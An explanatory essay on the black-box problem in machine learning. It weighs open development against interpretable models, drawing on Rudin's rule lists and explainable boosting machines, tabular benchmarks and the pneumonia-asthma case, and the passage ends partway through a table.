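# Can rigorous, transparent development produce AI models that are open to critique and not black boxes?

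## What is the black-box problem, and what does open development change?

The black-box problem is the difficulty of knowing why an AI model produces a given output, even for someone with full access to the model. The phrase comes from engineering, where a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs can be observed but whose workings are hidden. Courts, police forces, hospitals and welfare offices now use AI models to inform decisions about people, and people usually want a reason when a decision goes against them. One common proposal is open development, which means publishing a model's data, code, design choices, tests and known faults. How far that helps depends on what makes the model hard to understand.

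### Models, weights and training data

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, most of these are called weights. A training program, rather than a person, sets the parameters by running the model on many examples (the training data) and adjusting the numbers until the outputs are close to the right answers. In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, a study of algorithms in government, Busuioc (2020) says these systems differ from others because they learn their own rules from the data.

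A model can therefore have faults that nobody wrote into it. In *AI’s “Black Box” Problem*, Chesterman describes a résumé-screening program at Amazon that learned from ten years of data to mark down women's applications. Amazon had to shut it down when programmers discovered this.

Some models are easy to read. A bank could, for example, flag risky loans with a model that uses only missed payments and income. The model adds 2 points for each missed payment, subtracts 1 point for each £10,000 of income, and flags the applicant if the total is above zero. Someone with four missed payments and an income of £30,000 scores 8 − 3 = 5 and is flagged. Anyone who knows the two weights can see why, and could object that it is harsh for one missed payment to cancel out £20,000 of income.

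The simplest neural network, the perceptron of 1958, works in much the same way. It returns one if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and zero otherwise. A modern network stacks units of roughly this kind in layers, and one unit's output becomes an input to many others. Nobody chose what the units in the middle layers represent. Large language models have billions of weights.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel explains in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that a person with a network's weights and a new image could trace every neuron's response, layer by layer, and predict the label the network will give. That person would still not know why the network got the image right, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network sorts images differently. Many different lists of weights can also describe the same function, because reordering the units within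 a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The programmers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, had all its weights, but Chesterman notes that they could not explain how it came up with the strategies that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Even if a developer releases the whole training set, outsiders may be unable to tell what the model learned from which examples. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* discusses Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity and training opacity. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a model turns a given input into a given output. Training opacity means that they cannot say how the training data produced the weights, because training is so sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples. If the developer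 also released the code and that order, outsiders could rerun the training and get much the same weights, but they still would not understand the model.

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016, Jenna Burrell divided the causes of opacity into three, and much of the later literature starts from her list. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state hides how its system works. The second is a lack of technical skill, since reading and writing code is a specialist's job. The third is the scale and form of machine-learned computation, which Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), describes as a "mismatch between mathematical optimization" in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Training adjusts a huge number of quantities at once to reduce an error score, while people reason with a few named concepts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses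 keeping the causes separate because they call for different remedies.

Publication removes secrecy only about what is published, so a company that releases a model's weights but withholds its training data still keeps part of the model secret. A court can order disclosure if the owner refuses, so Chesterman sees no new legal problem in this kind of secrecy. In practice, there are strong interests against disclosure, as *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) warned, and developers have recently become more secretive. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford index that scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025.

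Training reduces the lack of technical skill. *The Tyranny of Data?* recommends teaching computational thinking more widely and giving independent expert advice to people affected by algorithmic decisions. Judges already call experts in other technical disputes. Expert advice reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because a defendant who relies on an expert still has to take the expert's word.

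The mismatch prevents even experts from understanding the model. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* divides the causes in the same way, and argues that better regulation and education can improve the first two but that the last is inherent to machine learning. The usual advice is to replace the model with one that people can read, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. By contrast, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) proposes that systems able to explain themselves could address both the lack of skill and the mismatch. If the model itself stays unreadable, the explanation has to be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces an account of the model's behaviour after training. Such an account helps only as far as it matches what the model computes.

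Burrell's categories overlap somewhat. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a person with all the necessary skill may still fail in practice because there are too many weights to go through. "Inherent" may also be too strong a word. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) argues that models are opaque partly because researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of them, something between the raw weights and the bare statement that the network recognises cats. If so, some of the mismatch reflects a gap in the science that could close. Publication does not close that gap, but it lets more people look for such descriptions inside a network, which requires access to the weights.

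### Transparency of the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel asks what skilled people may still be missing when they work with a complex system, even if nothing about it is kept secret from them. In answer, Creel divides transparency into three kinds.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. People can lose it even in software they wrote themselves. For example, teams add sub-models for clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation to a climate model over time, and programmers get them to work together using fixes that have no principled basis. After enough fixes, it becomes hard to say what algorithm the whole model follows.

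Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. By comparing the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.

Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run of a program, including the hardware and data it used. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, which nobody could discover by reading the algorithm or the code. Creel also treats biased data as a matter of run transparency. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, a risk score that counts prior arrests will reproduce that bias, and detecting it requires knowing how the arrest data was produced.

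One kind of transparency does not guarantee another. An open release of a neural network can make the code and the run largely transparent, since outsiders get the program and the weights and can also get the data, logs and hardware details. The release makes the algorithm only partly transparent, because machine learning involves two algorithms, one that trains the model and one that the model learns. Developers write the training algorithm and can publish it in full, but nobody wrote the learned algorithm, and the release contains it only as weights.

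### Open, interpretable and well tested

In public debate, the word "transparency" covers more than this. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. All three groups chiefly wanted transparency to provide accuracy and privacy, which neither public weights nor a readable formula can guarantee. Only 28% of users found that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The respondents came largely from a paid survey platform and the researchers' own networks, so the exact percentages call for some caution. It is plausible that current practice serves users less well, though, since technical people produce most of the documentation and know how to read it. According to *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Carlos Zednik goes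 further and holds that whether a model is a black box at all depends on the question a person asks about it.

Open development concerns what the developer published, and is a separate property from interpretability. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own calculation without needing a separate explanation. Under Zachary Lipton's test, which Creel discusses, a person must be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that someone could follow one path from input to output without understanding the model, because that path might be an easy one that leads straight to an error message.

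A model can pass thorough tests of its outputs even if it is secret and unreadable. Chesterman compares such testing with medicine, where a drug can reach the market because of good trials even if it is unclear precisely how the drug works. Publishing a readable model does not ensure that anyone tests it thoroughly before it goes into use.

Leaving testing aside, the other two properties give four combinations:

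| | Interpretable | Not interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications | A fully open language model, whose developer has released the weights, training data and code |
| **Secret** | COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use | A commercial language model that customers can reach only through the company's own service |

COMPAS's place in the table is partly an assumption, because outsiders cannot confirm that a person could follow its formula while the formula is secret. For the commercial language model, *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* describes how little outsiders may know about the training data, what the developer filtered out, the training and safety choices, and how the finished product is monitored. Publishing all of this would move the model up one row but not change its column. Busuioc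 recommends that public bodies prefer models in the top left cell, and uses "black box" for both kinds of failure, proprietary and technical.

### What being open to critique requires

The title question combines two claims. The first is that outsiders can criticise a model built carefully and in the open. The second is that such a model is no longer a black box, so people can know why it gives its outputs. Publication alone cannot establish the second claim, as the example of a fully open language model shows. People can also criticise a model before it is understood or even published. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, flagged the proprietary algorithm COMPAS as biased against black defendants.

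Effective criticism of a model requires more than a suspicious pattern in its outputs. Busuioc, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into information, explanation and the possibility of consequences. For a model, this means that critics need access and the ability to find a fault, and that someone must be obliged to act on it.

Outsiders need access to more than the code. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* argues that they would learn nothing from Facebook's News Feed algorithm without the data, and that releasing the data would violate users' privacy. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparency to whom?*, add that programmers seldom write discrimination into a system, but it can emerge from the learning process, where a code review will not find it. They also report the argument that releasing all of the code can help people abuse the system.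 Reddit, among the more transparent companies, keeps parts of its code closed for that reason.

Whether someone can find a fault depends on who is looking. Kemper and Kolkman argue that an organisation can share all its documents, procedures and code and still achieve no transparency if the relevant audience does not understand them. In their terms, such an organisation lacks a critical audience. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the related assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and having the power to govern it. An interpretable model makes the critic's work easier. A loan applicant could dispute the bank's two weights in conversation, whereas the critic of a neural network has to run experiments on it.

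In Busuioc's account, somebody must then answer to a body that can ask questions and pass judgement, such as a court, parliamentary committee, ombudsman or auditor, with sanctions or redress if it finds a failing. This duty falls on both the people who supply the model and those who use it. It also has to cover what officials do with an output, because most algorithms in government inform a human decision rather than make it alone. Publishing a model does not create this duty. A developer who posts weights can ignore complaints, and copies already downloaded will keep any fault the critics found.

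## Can an interpretable model be as accurate as a black box?

A bank or hospital is unlikely to adopt an interpretable model if it makes many more mistakes than a black box. Many people in machine learning expect this loss of accuracy, because a complicated model can pick up patterns that a simple one misses. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known dissenter, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

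### Objections to post-hoc explanation

People who use a black box for a serious decision often add a post-hoc explanation, and LIME and SHAP are two popular ways to produce one. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, collects the black box's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple model (usually a weighted sum) to the results. The weights show which variables mattered most to the predictions around that case. SHAP takes the difference between the black box's prediction for a case and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the input variables using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

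Rudin's main objection is that an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, it would be just as good a model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

Suppose a black box's risk score rises steadily with debt up to £20,000 and is flat after that. If LIME fits a straight line around an applicant who owes exactly £20,000, the line's slope will be about half the model's slope below £20,000. The applicant would wrongly conclude that borrowing more would raise the score.

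An explanation can also predict the black box's outputs well while using different variables. According to Rudin, this happened when ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the variables, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so an approximation can give weight to race even if the original formula never uses it. This objection concerns how COMPAS computes its scores, not whether its errors fall more heavily on black defendants.

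With images, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that a network relied on. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. The maps don't show what the network does with the highlighted parts.

The logical argument proves somewhat less than it seems to, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, "this model does not use your postcode" may be true even though nobody could rebuild the model from it. Small errors also may not matter to the person who asked. The argument does show that someone has to check how faithful an explanation is, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) still lists possible unfaithfulness as a drawback of LIME and SHAP. But if the only alternative were a much worse model, many people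 would reasonably accept an imperfect explanation. Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions therefore depends heavily on how accurate those models are.

### A rule list that matches COMPAS

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top, and the first rule that fits the case gives the prediction. Rudin compares COMPAS with this list, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

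1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences meets rule 2, so the list predicts arrest. A 30-year-old with the same record reaches the last line, so the list predicts no arrest. Anyone can also see that the list predicts arrest for an 18-year-old man with no record, and can object to that.

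It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error on the training data to earn its place. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them unseen. It found the best list in under a minute. Older methods added conditions one at a time and might end up with 200 where five would have done as well.

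COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that it and the three rules are equally accurate on the Broward County data, with similar rates of true and false positives and negatives, although the comparison table omits those rates. But COMPAS may be a weak benchmark. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks from its documentation that it would be interpretable if it were public. Matching or beating it is therefore little evidence of how three rules would compare with a strong machine-learned model. For that comparison, Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

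Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates in the lecture slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that if staff enter 137 answers by hand with a 1% error rate, a form has a 75% chance of containing at least one mistake. With the three inputs of the rule list, the chance would be about 3%. The slides cite Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

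### How an explainable boosting machine works

Many problems need more flexibility than a few rules. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalised additive model, meaning that it adds up a separate curve for each input variable. *FlagGAM* (2026) notes that an EBM can also include interactions, which are extra terms for variables that matter in combination. With pairs of variables, the formula is:

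g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is the curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of variables. The link function g converts the probability to a scale on which the terms can be added. For yes-or-no questions this is usually the log-odds, so a total score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The training program starts with flat curves and goes through the variables repeatedly, changing each curve slightly each time to reduce the remaining error. "Boosting" means adding up many small corrections in this way.

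The curves make a big difference. Rudin (2025) gives the example of age and reoffending in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The real risk falls with age and then levels off. A curve can follow that shape, whereas a linear model has to change the risk by the same amount for every year of age.

The following prediction is for a loan applicant. All the numbers are invented.

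| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | +1.1 |
| Income | £30,000 | +0.2 |
| Length of credit history | 2 years | +0.5 |
| Missed payments and credit history together | 3 and 2 years | +0.3 |
| **Total score** | | **+0.1** |

A score of 0.1 gives a probability of default of 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·¹), or about 52%. Suppose that if the applicant had a 15-year credit history, the history curve would contribute −0.4 and the pair term nothing. The score would be −1.1 and the probability 25%. The applicant can see exactly how much the short history raised the estimated probability, because the table shows the model's own calculation, not an approximation of it. This is why Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, consider LIME and SHAP unnecessary for interpretable models.

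A full EBM may have dozens of curves and pair terms, so it takes much longer to read than a rule list. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an EBM, and a well-known model of pneumonia risk belongs to the same family.

### Why a simple, accurate model might exist

Rudin's general argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably contains an interpretable model.

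*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains why. It measures the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ, and assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. If non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains at least one simple model, which must be accurate because the whole ball lies within this set of accurate models. So if there is room for four balls, there are at least four simple, accurate models.

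The argument depends mostly on the assumption that some simple model comes close to the complicated ones. Otherwise, the Rashomon set could be enormous and still contain no model that a person can read. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption for tables of data, where a single decision tree can approximate a large collection of trees quite well.

In their view, the set is so often large because outcomes are noisy. An outcome is noisy if the inputs do not fully determine it. For example, two people with identical credit records may borrow the same amount, and only one of them repays. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Lesia Semenova and colleagues argue that noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so a complicated model is more likely to learn chance patterns in its training data. The analyst sees it do badly on new data and switches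 to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models perform about as well as the best. For one kind of regression, they prove that adding noise to the inputs enlarges this share. In general, though, their argument also relies on analysts responding to noise by switching to simpler models.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests running several standard methods before searching for an interpretable model, which is computationally harder. If the standard methods all score similarly, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search is more likely to be worthwhile.

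Breiman drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, objected at the time. He had found that models with 27 to 36 variables performed the same on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

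Rudin thinks Breiman judged simple models by poor examples, namely linear models and trees built by CART, a 1984 method that never goes back to fix a bad split. Rudin and colleagues give some evidence for this from a standard test problem, where a CART tree with 16 end points was right on 69% of test cases and a modern optimised tree with only nine was right on 73%.

The Rashomon effect also complicates explanations, because equally accurate models can rely on different variables. On one credit dataset, Rudin and colleagues found that scrambling an outside credit-risk estimate raised one black box's loss (a measure of error) by 18%, but an interpretable model's by only 1%. *Can we Agree?* (2023) discusses this as a problem for post-hoc explanations, but it also affects interpretable models. An applicant refused by an interpretable model learns the true reason for its score, but another equally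 accurate model might have given a different reason or approved the loan.

### The FICO competition

That credit data came from the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge held by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. FICO supplied the credit histories of about 10,000 loan applicants, with 23 variables for each, and asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead. It groups the variables into ten subscales, calculates a risk score for each subscale, and combines the ten scores in a final formula.

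Rudin's slides report the results as accuracy and AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's team, additive risk model (Recognition Prize) | 73.8% | .806 |
| Most accurate black box, boosted decision trees | 73% | |
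| Black box with the best AUC, two-layer neural network | | .80 |
| IBM, model with six questions (first prize) | 71.8% | .62 |

IBM's AUC looks oddly low. The sample had roughly equal numbers of people who defaulted and people who repaid, so yes-or-no predictions alone, if right 71.8% of the time, would give an AUC of about .72. Comparing the accuracies is safer.

The result is best read as a tie, because when Rudin and colleagues repeated the comparison over ten test samples, each model's score varied by about two percentage points, more than the gap between the interpretable entry and the best black boxes. Plain logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, reached 73.1%. A decision tree with seven end points reached about 72% and took eight seconds to find.

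Other researchers have since found similar results on this data. In *TabArena*, a large benchmark of models for tabular data (data in rows and columns), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) report an AUC of .799 for an EBM and .801 for the best model of any kind.

### Images, sound and text

Predicting loan default suits Rudin's argument well, because each variable is meaningful by itself and the outcome is noisy. In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues contrast this kind of tabular data with raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word carries little information. They accept that neural networks currently have the advantage on raw data, but argue that interpretable neural networks can be as accurate as ordinary ones.

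Their main example is a network that classifies birds by comparing them with prototypes. During training, it picks out parts of the training pictures as typical of a species, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new picture, it measures how closely each part resembles the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are approximately as accurate as the black boxes they derive from. A user can see which part of the picture matched which prototype, but a deep network still computes the similarity, and nobody can follow that step the way they can follow a rule list.

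Medical images give a similar result. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a professional society's report of a lecture by Rudin, describes a black box that predicts breast cancer years ahead from mammograms. Rudin's team discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They built a much simpler model around that signal, and it performed "nearly as well". The simpler model lost some accuracy, but the discovery may be worth more than the accuracy lost.

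The evidence is thinnest for text, although developers have begun to build language models that are meant to be interpretable. Rudin attributes the dominance of huge networks in vision and language to the absence of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That seems right for pictures but fits language less well, because many different words can follow the same opening, which makes the next word random in Rudin's sense. Yet very large models predict it far better than small ones. Noise alone therefore does not guarantee that a simple model will be accurate enough. There also has to be a simple model close to the complicated ones, and nobody has found one for language.

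### The price of interpretability

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to measure any trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in a given case. It describes a model as a series of small steps that a person could follow one at a time, such as adding one variable to a formula or one split to a decision tree. The paper scores how hard the model is to follow by adding up the errors of the intermediate models, with a weight that sets how much the early steps count. It then finds the lowest possible error for each level of interpretability, which gives a curve showing how much accuracy is lost, if any, as the model is made more interpretable.

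Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight. The average squared error is 2.04 with neither variable, 0.42 with height alone, and 0.25 with both. But the best formula with both gives weight a negative coefficient, although heavier children tend to be older. The negative coefficient makes sense only when height is also in the formula, because among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger. A reader who wants every step to make sense could keep the best height-only formula unchanged and then add weight, but the error would fall only to 0.39. So the more accurate formula is harder to understand, even though both formulas use the same two variables.

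Rudin and colleagues agree that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. But they deny that interpretability in general reduces accuracy, since a model can be too large to fit on an index card and still be readable. Both views are consistent with the mathematics. Restricting a model's form can never reduce the lowest achievable error on the training data, but it can reduce the error on new cases by preventing the model from learning chance patterns in that data.

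*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by high-order interactions, meaning effects that depend on several variables at once. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for elderly patients who have kidney disease and also take a second drug. An EBM with single curves and pair terms can only approximate that pattern, while a decision tree could represent it in one branch.

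### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

TabArena is the most demanding of the recent comparisons. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets by hand, kept the 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks, and ran 16 types of model on them. They rank the models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. When each model was tuned and several versions of it were averaged, the neural network RealMLP led with 1569. LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, scored 1532, the EBM 1292 and linear models 919. With those ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four datasets in five.

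Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one. By another of the benchmark's measures, the best model on each dataset had on average 14% less error than the EBM and 8% less than LightGBM. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM had nearly the same Elo (1202 and 1206), which means much of the EBM's deficit comes from gaining less from tuning and averaging. One of the benchmark's authors helped create RealMLP, which they disclose.

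The individual datasets are more informative than the ranking:

| TabArena dataset | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | AUC | .786 | .799 | .801 |
| Diabetes | AUC | .831 | .840 | .844 |
| Credit card default | AUC | .745 | .784 | .788 |
| Coupon offers to drivers | AUC | .735 | .807 | .852 |
| House prices | Error (lower is better) | .324 | .228 | .199 |
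| Diamond prices | Error (lower is better) | 1,144 | 612 | 510 |

The first three are the kind of problem Rudin has in mind, and the EBM comes within .004 of the best model on each. Its error is about 15% higher than the best on house prices and 20% higher on diamonds. The diamond result fits Rudin's theory, because size and quality largely determine the price and leave little noise. The coupon result is harder to reconcile with it, because whether a driver accepts a coupon must be partly a matter of chance, yet the EBM is .045 behind on a dataset from a paper Rudin co-wrote. A different interpretable model might do better there. Most of the variables are categories, for which Rudin and colleagues recommend trees and rule lists, and TabArena did not include any of the modern optimised versions of these.

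The EBM does better on other benchmarks. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) ranks it first of six methods over 40 datasets, with an average rank of 2.75 against 2.80 for LightGBM. However, 16 of those datasets are synthetic, and on the 24 real ones LightGBM has a slightly higher average AUC (.909 against .908). In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM outperforms XGBoost, another popular tree-based black box, at predicting numerical outcomes, though other black boxes do better than the EBM. A black box chose the pairs of variables for that EBM. The datasets came from PMLB, a collection in which Erickson and colleagues found many artificial datasets.

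*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) finds that additive models without pair terms are less accurate than XGBoost. Its new model, which lets the curve for one variable change with the values of others, closes a median of only 37% of the gap when predicting numbers and 31% when predicting categories.

How close an interpretable model comes to a black box in accuracy depends on the model and the dataset. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost, a black box, scores .942 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a decision tree scores .844 and logistic regression .476. On another, logistic regression nearly matches XGBoost, with .701 against .716. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches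 for a short formula, perform best. The paper also finds that methods designed to produce very small models take significantly longer to train.

Black-box models for tables have improved. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained on many tables, so it can make predictions for a new one without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. But the advantage depends on the data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN-3 beats XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on a diabetes dataset (.842 to .828) but loses on MIMIC, a set of hospital records (.792 to .819). Very little is known about how the TabPFN models carry out their computations, according to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which describes itself as the first analysis of their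 inner workings.

All these benchmarks use fixed datasets, so they don't measure what Rudin considers the main benefit of interpretable models, which is that people can use them to improve the data. When Rudin's team predicted electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms were at most 1% apart on the same data. The larger gains came after power engineers read the interpretable models and pointed out errors in the data, which the team then corrected. This is one researcher's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but an interpretable model could plausibly end up more accurate this way.

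Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Companies that charge for each prediction have little reason to report this voluntarily, since a simple public formula could wipe out their profits. The benchmarks are a reason to start with the weaker rule, because the loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing to a fifth more error, and only a test on the data in question can show how large it is.

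## Do people find a model's faults when they can read it?

An interpretable model can learn something dangerous from its data, just as a black box can. Supporters of interpretable models expect people to notice, because people can read what the model learned. The best-known case in which people did notice involves pneumonia.

### Asthma and the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of .86 on one dataset, compared with .77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

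The pattern was in the data, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on those outcomes learns that asthma lowers the risk of death. A hospital that relied on the model might send asthma patients home, where they would be in much more danger than most pneumonia patients.

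The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, although nobody could see this in the weights. They could have fixed this fault, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they were more worried about faults they had not found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, despite their lower accuracy. The logistic regression had the same asthma fault, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

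Caruana's team later returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 input variables. They fitted an additive model with pair terms, the family that EBMs belong to. Its AUC was .857, slightly better than .843 for logistic regression and .846 for random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care.

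Because the model adds up its terms, a person can fix one without changing the others. In an invented example, a patient's score without the asthma term is −2.2, a risk of about 10%, and asthma contributes −0.3, which lowers the risk to about 8%. Deleting the term returns the risk to 10%. That is probably still too low for someone with asthma who stays at home, so a doctor might redraw the term to make asthma raise the score. The doctor would have to decide by how much, because few asthma patients in the data went without intensive care. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits.

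The asthma pattern is a fault only for some uses of the model. Caruana (2022) points out in lecture slides that the unedited model works well for health insurers. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, and asthma patients who get it do have a lower risk. To recognise the problem, the researchers had to know how hospitals treat asthma and what the predictions were for.

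The case shows that experts can find a serious fault by reading a model, but they can also miss others. The 1990s project had readable models of its own and still overlooked the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Caruana's team already knew about the asthma pattern when they looked, and they did not confirm their explanation for the other two. Nobody gave a second team the neural network to see what they would find.

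### The flat-price experiments

Reading a model might help people predict its output, notice when a particular output is wrong, or notice that the model has learned a wrong pattern. The pneumonia researchers noticed a wrong pattern, but controlled experiments have mostly tested people on individual outputs. These experiments show that readability helps people predict an output, but not that it helps them notice a wrong one.

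*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model.

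Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and everyone given a model saw the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model differed. Some people had a model that used two variables and others had one that used all eight, and in each case half could see the weights. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model. The two-variable model added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

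In the first experiment, people practised on ten flats and then judged twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats were chosen to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model valued each extra bathroom as highly as 350 square feet, so its prices for these flats were far too high. Anyone who could see the weights could in principle have worked this out.

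People who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed its predictions most accurately. On ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-variable black box did, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model. On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. On the two-bathroom flat, which was a real sale, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people with a black box. People with no model did better on that flat than people with one.

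| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of seeing the weights on estimates for the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
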